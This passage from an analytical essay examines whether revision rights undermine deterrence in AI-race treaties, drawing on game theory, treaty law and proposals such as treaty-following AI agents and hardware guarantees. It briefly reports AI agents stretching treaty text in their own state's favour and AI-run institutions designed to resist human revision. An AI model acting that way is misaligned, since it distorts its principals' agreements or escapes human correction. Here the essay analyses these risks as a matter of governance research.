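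A joint revision would be straightforward. The article lists procedures for amendment, withdrawal and the suspension of obligations after a breach as ordinary parts of such a treaty, though it leaves open when a party should be allowed to withdraw. It allows for amendments that might bind only some parties, provided each agent can identify which version applies to its own state. If two rivals amended the treaty to excuse a breach, their agents would follow the new text.

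A suspension clause would matter a great deal after a breach. Suppose one rival gets around its agents' restrictions and starts to race. The other rival's agents might refuse to help it catch up, because exceeding the limits is still a breach unless the treaty permits doing so in response to another party's breach. The clause would have to specify when the limits stop applying, and for how long.

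The parties might be able to excuse a breach without amending the agreement. One option in the article is for agents to follow the interpretation rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. These rules start from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose, but Article 31 also requires interpreters to take account of any later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means. Two rivals who wanted to overlook a suspicious training run could therefore agree that the treaty had never covered it. The alternative is a special set of rules with its own tribunal, which would give an outsider some control over such reinterpretations.

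One government acting alone might also exploit the way its AI agent interprets the agreement. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that training can encourage systems to tell users what they want to hear, so an agent may stretch the text in its own state's favour. The evidence on current systems' legal ability is mixed. AI-written submissions received average to superior scores in an international moot court competition, although judges found their substantive analysis weak. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct way to identify a rule of customary law but did not use it. *Treaty-Following AI* concludes that today's agents are probably too unreliable for the scheme, but that future ones should be better.

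A government that runs its own agents could also replace them with less scrupulous ones, or route forbidden work through a department whose agents the treaty doesn't cover. Either would in practice let it revise the treaty unilaterally. Each party would need to verify which agents the other was using and that those agents were still following the treaty. FlexHEGs might help, since Petrie and colleagues think guarantee processors could confirm that a developer trained a model to follow a particular written constitution. They consider it an open problem to do this without exposing the developer's secrets.

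The article also recommends treating AI agents' conduct as that of the state that deploys them, and suggests that the treaty could say so explicitly. Current law leaves it uncertain whether a state is responsible for everything its AI agents do, so a government might admit that its agent broke the limits but deny breaching the treaty. The parties to a machine-enforced agreement would have a similar reason to settle the question of responsibility in advance, because the machine can respond only to breaches that its rules cover.

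### A draft that leaves enforcement to states

Aaron Scher and colleagues on the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, propose an agreement with a very different means of enforcement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and restrict dangerous research, and a coalition led by the United States and China would monitor AI chips to check compliance. An international technical body would help keep the thresholds up to date as methods improved.

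If a state seems to be trying to build a superintelligence, the draft allows other states to act against it. They are supposed to start with measures such as trade restrictions and sanctions if there is time. As a last resort, they can sabotage the project, seize its chips or destroy its facilities by force. None of these actions is automatic, so a government has to decide each time whether to act.

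Withdrawing is also difficult. A state must give twelve months' notice, and during that time it must give up its large clusters of AI chips and help inspectors confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous systems after it leaves. Canada faced no comparable requirement when it left the Kyoto Protocol.

The states could grant a waiver without a vote or signature, simply by not acting. But the waiver would fail if any state able to stop the project did so. The draft's punishment, destroying a violator's data centre, stops one dangerous project and leaves everyone else's limits in place, whereas the rivals' agreement punishes by lifting the limits, which starts more such projects. A government that feared superintelligence might therefore prefer to punish under the draft, although it would have to weigh this against the risk of war with a nuclear power.

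### Institutions built to outlast their founders

AI could also make an agreement much harder to change than any treaty. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that a sufficiently powerful coalition could use AGI to build an institution that pursued a fixed set of goals for millions of years or more.

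Human institutions drift because their members die, change their minds or disagree about what the founders meant. An institution run by AI systems would not have to drift in this way. It could store exact copies of its goals in many places and compare them to correct errors. It could also keep a copy of an AI system that understood what the founders wanted, and consult it about cases they had not foreseen. If other AI systems loyal to the same goals did the institution's work and defended it, no human official would have to cooperate.

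Finnveden and colleagues argue that this is feasible, but they do not recommend it. The founders of such an institution could include or omit a revision procedure, and they could lock in a few rules while leaving the rest to ordinary politics. If they omitted the procedure, even a later agreement among all the world's governments might not be enough to cancel a punishment or a badly written rule. FlexHEGs could not do anything close to this, since their ruleset always depends on the approvers' signatures, but the possibility means that people may not always be able to undo their agreements.

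### Programs that read each other

Computer scientists have studied a simpler version of machine enforcement in which the parties write their commitments as programs. In *Program Equilibrium*, Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) let each player in a one-off game submit a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. In the rivals' game, each could submit a program that keeps to the limits if the other program is identical to it and otherwise exceeds them. If both do so, each gets 2. A rival that submits any other program gets at most 0, because its opponent's program will exceed the limits.

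Cooperation here doesn't depend on patience, because the response comes in the same round as the breach. The players also can't waive the punishment, because both have acted by the time either learns that the programs differ. Tennenholtz proved that players can support any outcome this way if they can produce it by choosing their actions independently and it gives each player at least as much as that player could guarantee itself.

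Under this design, two programs with the same purpose but slightly different wording would punish each other. *Robust Program Equilibrium* (Caspar Oesterheld, 2019) describes a more robust version. Its program cooperates with a small probability, and otherwise simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. Two such programs can cooperate even if their text differs.

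Programs can still commit their owners to a harmful clash, for instance if each demands the larger share of a benefit. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé let the programs themselves renegotiate. Each program has a default plan and a set of other outcomes it would accept. The programs first work out what their default plans would lead to. If they both accept an outcome better for both, they switch to it, and otherwise they carry out the defaults.

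DiGiovanni and colleagues show that each player prefers a program that can renegotiate, under mild conditions on the players' beliefs. Roughly, a player must not expect the other's program to treat it worse for being willing to renegotiate. Renegotiation can only replace a result with one that is better for both players. They also show that each player should accept at least those improvements that leave it with the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. That payoff is the most that such renegotiation can guarantee a player.

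This guarantee could encourage tougher bargaining. Suppose players A and B each use a program that can demand or yield. Each player gets 2 if both programs yield and 0 if both demand. If only one demands, its player gets 3 and the other gets 1. Without renegotiation, demanding is better for A only if the chance that B will demand is below one half. The lowest payoff in any efficient outcome is 1, so renegotiation can raise the payoffs when both demand from 0 each to 1 each. Demanding is then better for A unless B is certain to demand, in which case A gets 1 either way. The result of DiGiovanni and colleagues takes A's beliefs about B's program as given, so it does not rule out that both players choose tougher programs because they expect to lose less if both demand.

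In the rivals' game, the guaranteed minimum doesn't give the programs a reason to call off the punishment. In one of the efficient outcomes, A keeps to the limits while B exceeds them, and A gets −1, which is worse than the 0 it gets from mutual defection. The programs would return to the limits only if both owners had included that among the outcomes their programs could accept after a breach. An owner who wanted its threat to work could leave out that option before submitting its program, but it would also have to give up the power to restore it after a breach.

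## Would a human revision right undo deterrence in an AI race?

A joint revision right undoes deterrence if the injured party would rather restore the agreement than punish the breach. This need not happen between rivals with the same payoffs. The advantage of racing alone tempts a violator, but it also gives the injured party a reason to insist on penance, in which the violator holds back while the injured party races.

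Real rivals may differ in how much they fear a race. The example below applies Farrell and Maskin's test to such a case. This example and the later calculations about fines, reviews and decisive leads are illustrations, not published results.

### When only one side fears the race

Suppose party 2 believes that every racer, itself included, adds to the risk of a catastrophe, and counts this as a loss of 2 per racer in each period. Party 1 does not share this fear. The payoffs, with party 1's first, become:

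| | Party 2 restrains | Party 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1 restrains | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| Party 1 races | 3, −3 | 0, −4 |

Party 1's payoffs, and so its temptation, are the same as before. Party 2 now does better by restraining whatever party 1 does.

Without renegotiation, patient parties could sustain mutual restraint. Under one such plan, both race for one period after a breach and then return to the limits, and the punishment starts again if either fails to carry it out. As in the rivals' game, this deters party 1 if δ is at least 1/2. The punishment is very bad for party 2, but refusing to race would only raise its payoff from −4 to −3 and bring the same punishment a period later, so it carries out its part if δ is at least 1/6. When δ is at least 1/2, neither party gains by departing from the plan on its own, so the plan is subgame-perfect.

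But both parties would rather waive the punishment. A waiver raises party 1's payoff for the period from 0 to 2 and party 2's from −4 to 2. Penance, in which party 2 races while party 1 keeps to the limits, hurts party 2 much less but has the same weakness, because party 2 gets 1 from it and would get 2 from a waiver.

A more elaborate punishment wouldn't help. By Farrell and Maskin's theorem, the punishment must keep party 1's payoff at 2 or less even if party 1 resists by racing, so party 2 must race with a probability of at least one third. Racing always lowers party 2's own payoff, so even if party 1 submits, party 2 averages at most about 1.67. Every punishment by racing therefore gives party 2 less than 2, and mutual restraint is not weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP) at any discount factor.

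Whether party 2 would punish a breach depends on how much it fears racing. If it loses *f* for each racer, it gets 3 − *f* by racing alone. It prefers penance to a waiver only if *f* is below 1, and the same condition determines whether it would be tempted to breach the agreement itself. In this game, a party that is too afraid of racing to cheat is therefore also too afraid to punish. This would do no harm if both rivals had the same fear, because neither would be tempted once *f* exceeded 1 and there would be nothing to deter. The problem arises when only one party is that afraid, because the other is still tempted to breach and would go unpunished.

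The parties could still sustain an agreement that is worse for party 2. Suppose it allows party 1 to race alone in one period out of four. Party 1 then averages 2.25 and party 2 averages 0.75. Party 2 would now insist on penance, which gives it a payoff of 1, and patient parties could sustain this agreement in a WRP equilibrium. (With randomised punishments, letting party 1 race in slightly more than one period in sixteen would be enough.) Party 2 makes its threat credible by accepting an agreement that it values less and that allows some of the racing it wanted to prevent.

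### A fine that the fearful party would keep

Now suppose the machine charges any party that exceeds the limits a fine of 1.5 per period and pays it to the other party. If both race, the fines cancel out:

| | Party 2 restrains | Party 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1 restrains | 2, 2 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| Party 1 races | 1.5, −1.5 | 0, −4 |

Party 1 now does better by showing restraint, whatever party 2 does. If the machine collects the fine immediately, this holds however impatient party 1 is. If it collects the fine a period later, this holds only if δ is at least 2/3.

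If party 1 breaches anyway and asks for a waiver, party 2 will refuse. Party 1's racing has already harmed party 2, and a waiver would not undo that harm. Party 2 gets 1.5 if it refuses and nothing if it signs. Party 1 can't gain by buying the waiver either, since the fine is a pure transfer. Party 2's fear makes no difference here, because nobody has to race to collect a fine.

The machine must already hold a large enough deposit from party 1, though. If party 1 abandons the agreement and races alone forever, it gains 1 in every period. That is worth 10 at δ = 0.9 and 100 at δ = 0.99, so party 1 would leave if its deposit were smaller. A more patient party must therefore deposit more, even though patience usually helps an agreement.

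It's also unclear why party 1 would join. Without an agreement, party 2 would restrain itself out of fear and party 1 would get 3 per period, more than the 2 it would get under the agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if the leading developer doesn't want an equal agreement, the state that is behind could offer concessions. In this example, any payment between 1 and 5 per period would leave both parties better off than they would be without an agreement. With a payment of 2, party 1 would get 4 instead of 3, and party 2 would get 0 instead of −3. Stopping the payments whenever party 1 breaches would also serve as a penalty that party 2 would be glad to impose.

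### Four powers in one right

A joint revision right combines four powers: changing future limits, correcting a machine's error, canceling a penalty already incurred, and ending the agreement. Only the power to cancel penalties directly threatens deterrence. Deterrence depends on whether a party considering a breach expects to be punished, and raising next year's limit or honestly correcting a false alarm doesn't change that expectation.

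Even that power is dangerous only for penalties that hurt both parties.

Even if the rivals lost only the power to cancel penalties and kept their other powers, they could get the same effect by changing future limits. Suppose the agreement allows each rival 100 units of computing power per year, party 1 uses 150, and the machine deducts the extra 50 from party 1's next allowance. The rivals can raise that allowance by 50, much as the members of the Kyoto Protocol could have done for a country that had exceeded its emissions limit. If the penalty is to lift the limits on both sides, they can adopt "new" limits identical to the old ones. They could even raise the previous year's limit retroactively, so that the record no longer shows a breach.

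The rivals can also cancel the punishment more crudely, by ending the agreement. The machine then stops the punishment and returns their deposits. The next day they sign an identical agreement, under which nobody has committed a breach.

These powers can also put a fine at risk, because party 1 can demand a refund in exchange for signing something else. If the limits expire unless both parties renew them, as in some proposals for AI chips, party 1 can refuse to renew until party 2 returns the fine of 1.5. Party 2 would lose 5 in every period in which party 1 raced alone, so it may well give in, even though it would have rejected a request for a waiver alone. The bargaining formula leaves this out because it assumes that the parties negotiate only about the penalty.

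The power to correct errors has a similar loophole if the rivals themselves decide what counts as an error. After a breach that both want to overlook, they can agree that the software misread the data.

### The case for keeping a revision right

Despite these problems, the rivals may have reason to keep the right, because an agreement that nobody can revise has serious drawbacks, even for a party that never cheats.

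Suppose the penalty is 10 and the monitoring software has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each period. An honest party then loses 0.5 per period on average. Now add a review that clears 90 per cent of false alarms but also wrongly clears 10 per cent of real breaches. If the software detects every breach, the results are:

| Rule after an alarm | Honest party's expected loss per period | Expected penalty for a breach |
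|---|---|---|
| Nobody can revise the penalty | 0.50 | 10 |
| A review as described | 0.05 | 9 |
| The rivals can waive a penalty that hurts both equally | 0 | 0 |

The review cuts an honest party's expected penalty by nine-tenths, from 0.5 to 0.05, but cuts the expected penalty for a breach by only a tenth, from 10 to 9. Because an honest party also risks being punished, deterrence depends on the difference between the two penalties. The review lowers that difference from 9.5 to 8.95, so it weakens deterrence even less than the last column suggests.

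The benefit is greater if a false alarm starts a permanent race, as in the rivals' original agreement. At δ = 0.9, mutual restraint is worth 20 to each rival if the machine never makes a mistake, but only about 13.8 if there is a 5 per cent chance in each period that a mistake will end the agreement for good. The review would raise this to about 19.1. A breach would still be worth less than 5, so compliance would remain far more attractive.

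False alarms may also outnumber real ones. If a rival breaches the agreement in 1 per cent of periods and the software has the error rate above, only about one alarm in six is genuine, so a machine that punished every alarm would usually punish a rival that had complied. Nearly two-thirds of the alarms that remain after the review are genuine.

The rivals also need to change the limits because nobody can know in advance which ones will be right. In *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) point out that there is no mature science for predicting improvements in AI. They want authorised parties to be able to update the rules on chips to respond to new dangers and to permit work that turns out to be safe. Aarne and Petrie add that better algorithms could make computations below the original threshold dangerous. Fixed limits could therefore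 become both too strict for some work and too lax for other work.

These are strong arguments for letting people correct errors and change limits. They are much weaker arguments for letting the rivals cancel penalties for real breaches, since a review can deal with false alarms without that power. But the penalty for a real breach could do more harm than anyone foresaw, for example if a shutdown disabled hospitals. If nobody can cancel it, people have to live with a result that everyone involved considers terrible. No rule about errors solves this, and the rivals would have to weigh that risk against the deterrence they would lose by allowing penalties to be cancelled.

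### Who could run the review?

The rivals are poor judges of false alarms, whatever the penalty. If the penalty hurts both, they want to clear every alarm, including the genuine ones. If it is a fine of 10, the rival that receives it gains 10 from a false alarm and has no reason to admit that the alarm was false. So whether both rivals agree to clear an alarm doesn't show whether a breach occurred.

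Other governments may have a stake too, since most would want to avoid a renewed race and a state that received the fines would want to uphold them. A permanent panel of technical experts seems better if its members have fixed terms and get the same pay whatever they decide. But somebody has to appoint them, and a powerful rival could threaten to leave the agreement if it lost a ruling.

Independent evaluators embedded in AI companies would have better access to the evidence. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) mentions embedded evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, as a way to reveal progress before a company releases a model. However, evaluators who depend on a company for access might hesitate to accuse it. An AI system could also run the review, but if it resembled the monitoring software, it might repeat the same mistakes.

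The reviewers' instructions matter as much as their independence. Reviewers should decide only whether a breach happened. If they may also decide whether punishing it would be wise, they will face the same pressure to forgive as the rivals do. The European Commission had that kind of discretion when it spared Spain and Portugal.

The 10 per cent error rate for real breaches may also be optimistic, because a rival that knows how the review works will try to make its breach look like a typical false alarm.

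### What recent models of AI races add

Fudenberg and Koh study two identical firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from pausing to racing at full speed. (They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.) Safety research advances at a constant speed, slower than racing. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can avoid this by "pacing", or advancing only as fast as safety does.

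One way to sustain pacing is to threaten to race forever after any departure from it. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if the risk of disaster is not too high, this threat works if and only if permanent pacing is at least as profitable for each firm as mutual racing. But if pacing is strictly better for both, then after a small departure they would also want to call off the threat, wait for safety to catch up, and resume pacing. Fudenberg and Koh do not study renegotiation, but their threat seems to have the same problem as permanent defection in the rivals' game.

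They also describe a plan without this threat. A firm that gets ahead may pause while the other races to catch up, and then both pace. In their main model, this is an equilibrium under the same condition on profits. The pause resembles penance because the follower gains ground while the leader stands still. The follower therefore has no obvious reason to release the leader. Their model thus supports the view that similar rivals can restrain themselves even if they can renegotiate.

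This doesn't mean that they will. Suppose racing increases a firm's profits at a rate of 2, a rival's racing reduces them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the maximum speed. If the effective risk of disaster is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain permanent pacing. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and a firm can't bring about pacing by slowing down alone. In one such case, a leader that slows down temporarily against a rival that never stops racing gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races. Above 1, always racing is no longer an equilibrium.

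A model with unequal players gives a less comforting result. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), considers two states that each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, which harms both states. Depending on the stakes, both may pause, both may race, or each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do so. In another case, called Subversion, the leading state pauses and the laggard races.

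The payoffs below follow from their formulas if the winner takes everything and losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good. (The other parameters are a capability gap of 0.2 and a technological uncertainty of 0.1.) The leader's payoff comes first:

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| Leader races | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

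Whatever the other does, the leader does better by pausing and the laggard does better by racing. This is the same pattern as in the unequal-risk example, although here both states consider a loss of control equally bad. The laggard races because it would probably lose if both paused, whereas the leader has a good position to protect. If the states faced these payoffs repeatedly, the leader could not credibly punish the laggard by racing, because it would get at most 0.53 while racing, compared with 0.88 from a mutual pause. The states choose only once in the original model, so this is an analogy, but it suggests that the party that can't credibly threaten to race may be the stronger one.

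Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because it is so dangerous that each state would rather cooperate as long as the other does. If they are right, a revision right can't undo deterrence, because neither state is tempted to cheat on a rival that complies. Each state does need evidence that the other is complying. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, combines the two views in one model that also accounts for states' beliefs about costs and timelines.

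Greater danger does not always produce restraint. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that once a market exceeds a critical size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more hopeful about states, and concludes that cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. Under a race agreement, the danger reduces the temptation to breach, but it also makes the injured party more eager to waive any punishment that involves more racing.

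### Leads that no penalty can reverse

Repeated-game theory assumes that the parties face much the same game after a breach as before it. That may be false in an AI race, because the violator could gain a permanent lead.

Suppose that in the rivals' original game, a breach gives the violator some chance of a decisive lead before anyone can respond. Let such a lead be worth 40 from the next period on, twice the value of continued cooperation at δ = 0.9. If the attempt fails, the violator does one period of penance. The violator then gains from a breach if the chance of success is above about 8 per cent. Harsher penalties have a limited effect, because they apply only when the attempt fails. Even if a failed attempt left the violator with nothing in every later period, the violator would still gain from a breach if the chance of success was above about 47 per cent.

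Slow detection can have a similar effect without a decisive victory. In another version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly races during the delay gains a lead that its rival can never close, because both race at the same speed afterwards. At intermediate levels of risk, the threat of a race sustains pacing only if the delay is short enough. With the growth rates above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant disaster risk of 0.75, their formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.27 units of time. After a delay that long, the violator's lead makes its profits about 14 per cent higher than they would be against an equally advanced rival.

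Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse conclude that an agreement must prevent breaches, not just deter them, because a catastrophe could make later penalties pointless. They favour chips that block forbidden computations. If the chips work, the rivals depend much less on punishment, so a right to waive punishment matters less. If one rival defeats the chips and wins a decisive lead, the right to waive also makes little difference, because that rival can probably ignore the penalty.

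Some researchers doubt that a violator could win decisively. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie thought that if the parties could verify compliance almost in real time, a violator might have only hours to complete a decisive action, which they did not consider particularly plausible. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even AGI would not allow a state to disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival reliably or defend itself perfectly against one, so a state with a huge lead in AI still could not invade such a rival safely. This makes total victory less likely, but a violator could still gain a lasting economic or military advantage, which may be enough to make a breach worthwhile.

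### When the parties disagree about the risk

The examples so far assume that each party knows how much the other fears a race, but even experts disagree about what makes a race dangerous. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it encourages companies and countries to cut corners on safety. Governments that listened to different experts could disagree widely about how severe the same punishment would be.

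Two states that value victory equally can expect different payoffs from a race if they disagree about the risk of catastrophe. In Aarne and Petrie's model of a race between two powers, suppose that winning is worth twice as much as cooperation and that the first to defect has a 60 per cent chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. A state that puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent expects 1.08 from defecting first, compared with 1 from cooperation, so it is tempted to defect. A state that puts the risk at 40 per cent expects only 0.72 and is not tempted. If the more optimistic state defects, the pessimistic one expects 0.48 from the race and about 1 from restoring the agreement. It would therefore want to waive retaliation.

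A fearful party has a reason to hide its fear. Suppose party 1 doesn't know whether party 2 is an ordinary rival, which would insist on one period of penance, or a fearful one, which would forgive every breach. At δ = 0.9, compliance is worth 20 to party 1. Breaching once against an ordinary rival is worth 18.3, and breaching in every period against a fearful one is worth 30. Party 1 would therefore test party 2 with a breach if it put the chance that party 2 was fearful above about 15 per cent.

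But party 2 might not forgive the breach. Racing during one period of penance leaves it 1 worse off than a waiver would. But if a waiver revealed its fear and party 1 then raced alone, party 2 would lose 5 in every later period. So it may punish the breach to protect its reputation, even though it would prefer a waiver if party 1 already knew of its fear. This could restore some of the deterrence that is lost in the unequal-risk example, but only while party 2's fear stays secret. A government that publicly warns that a race would be catastrophic may persuade its rival to take the danger seriously. If the rival is not persuaded, it can infer from the warning that the government is unlikely to retaliate by racing.
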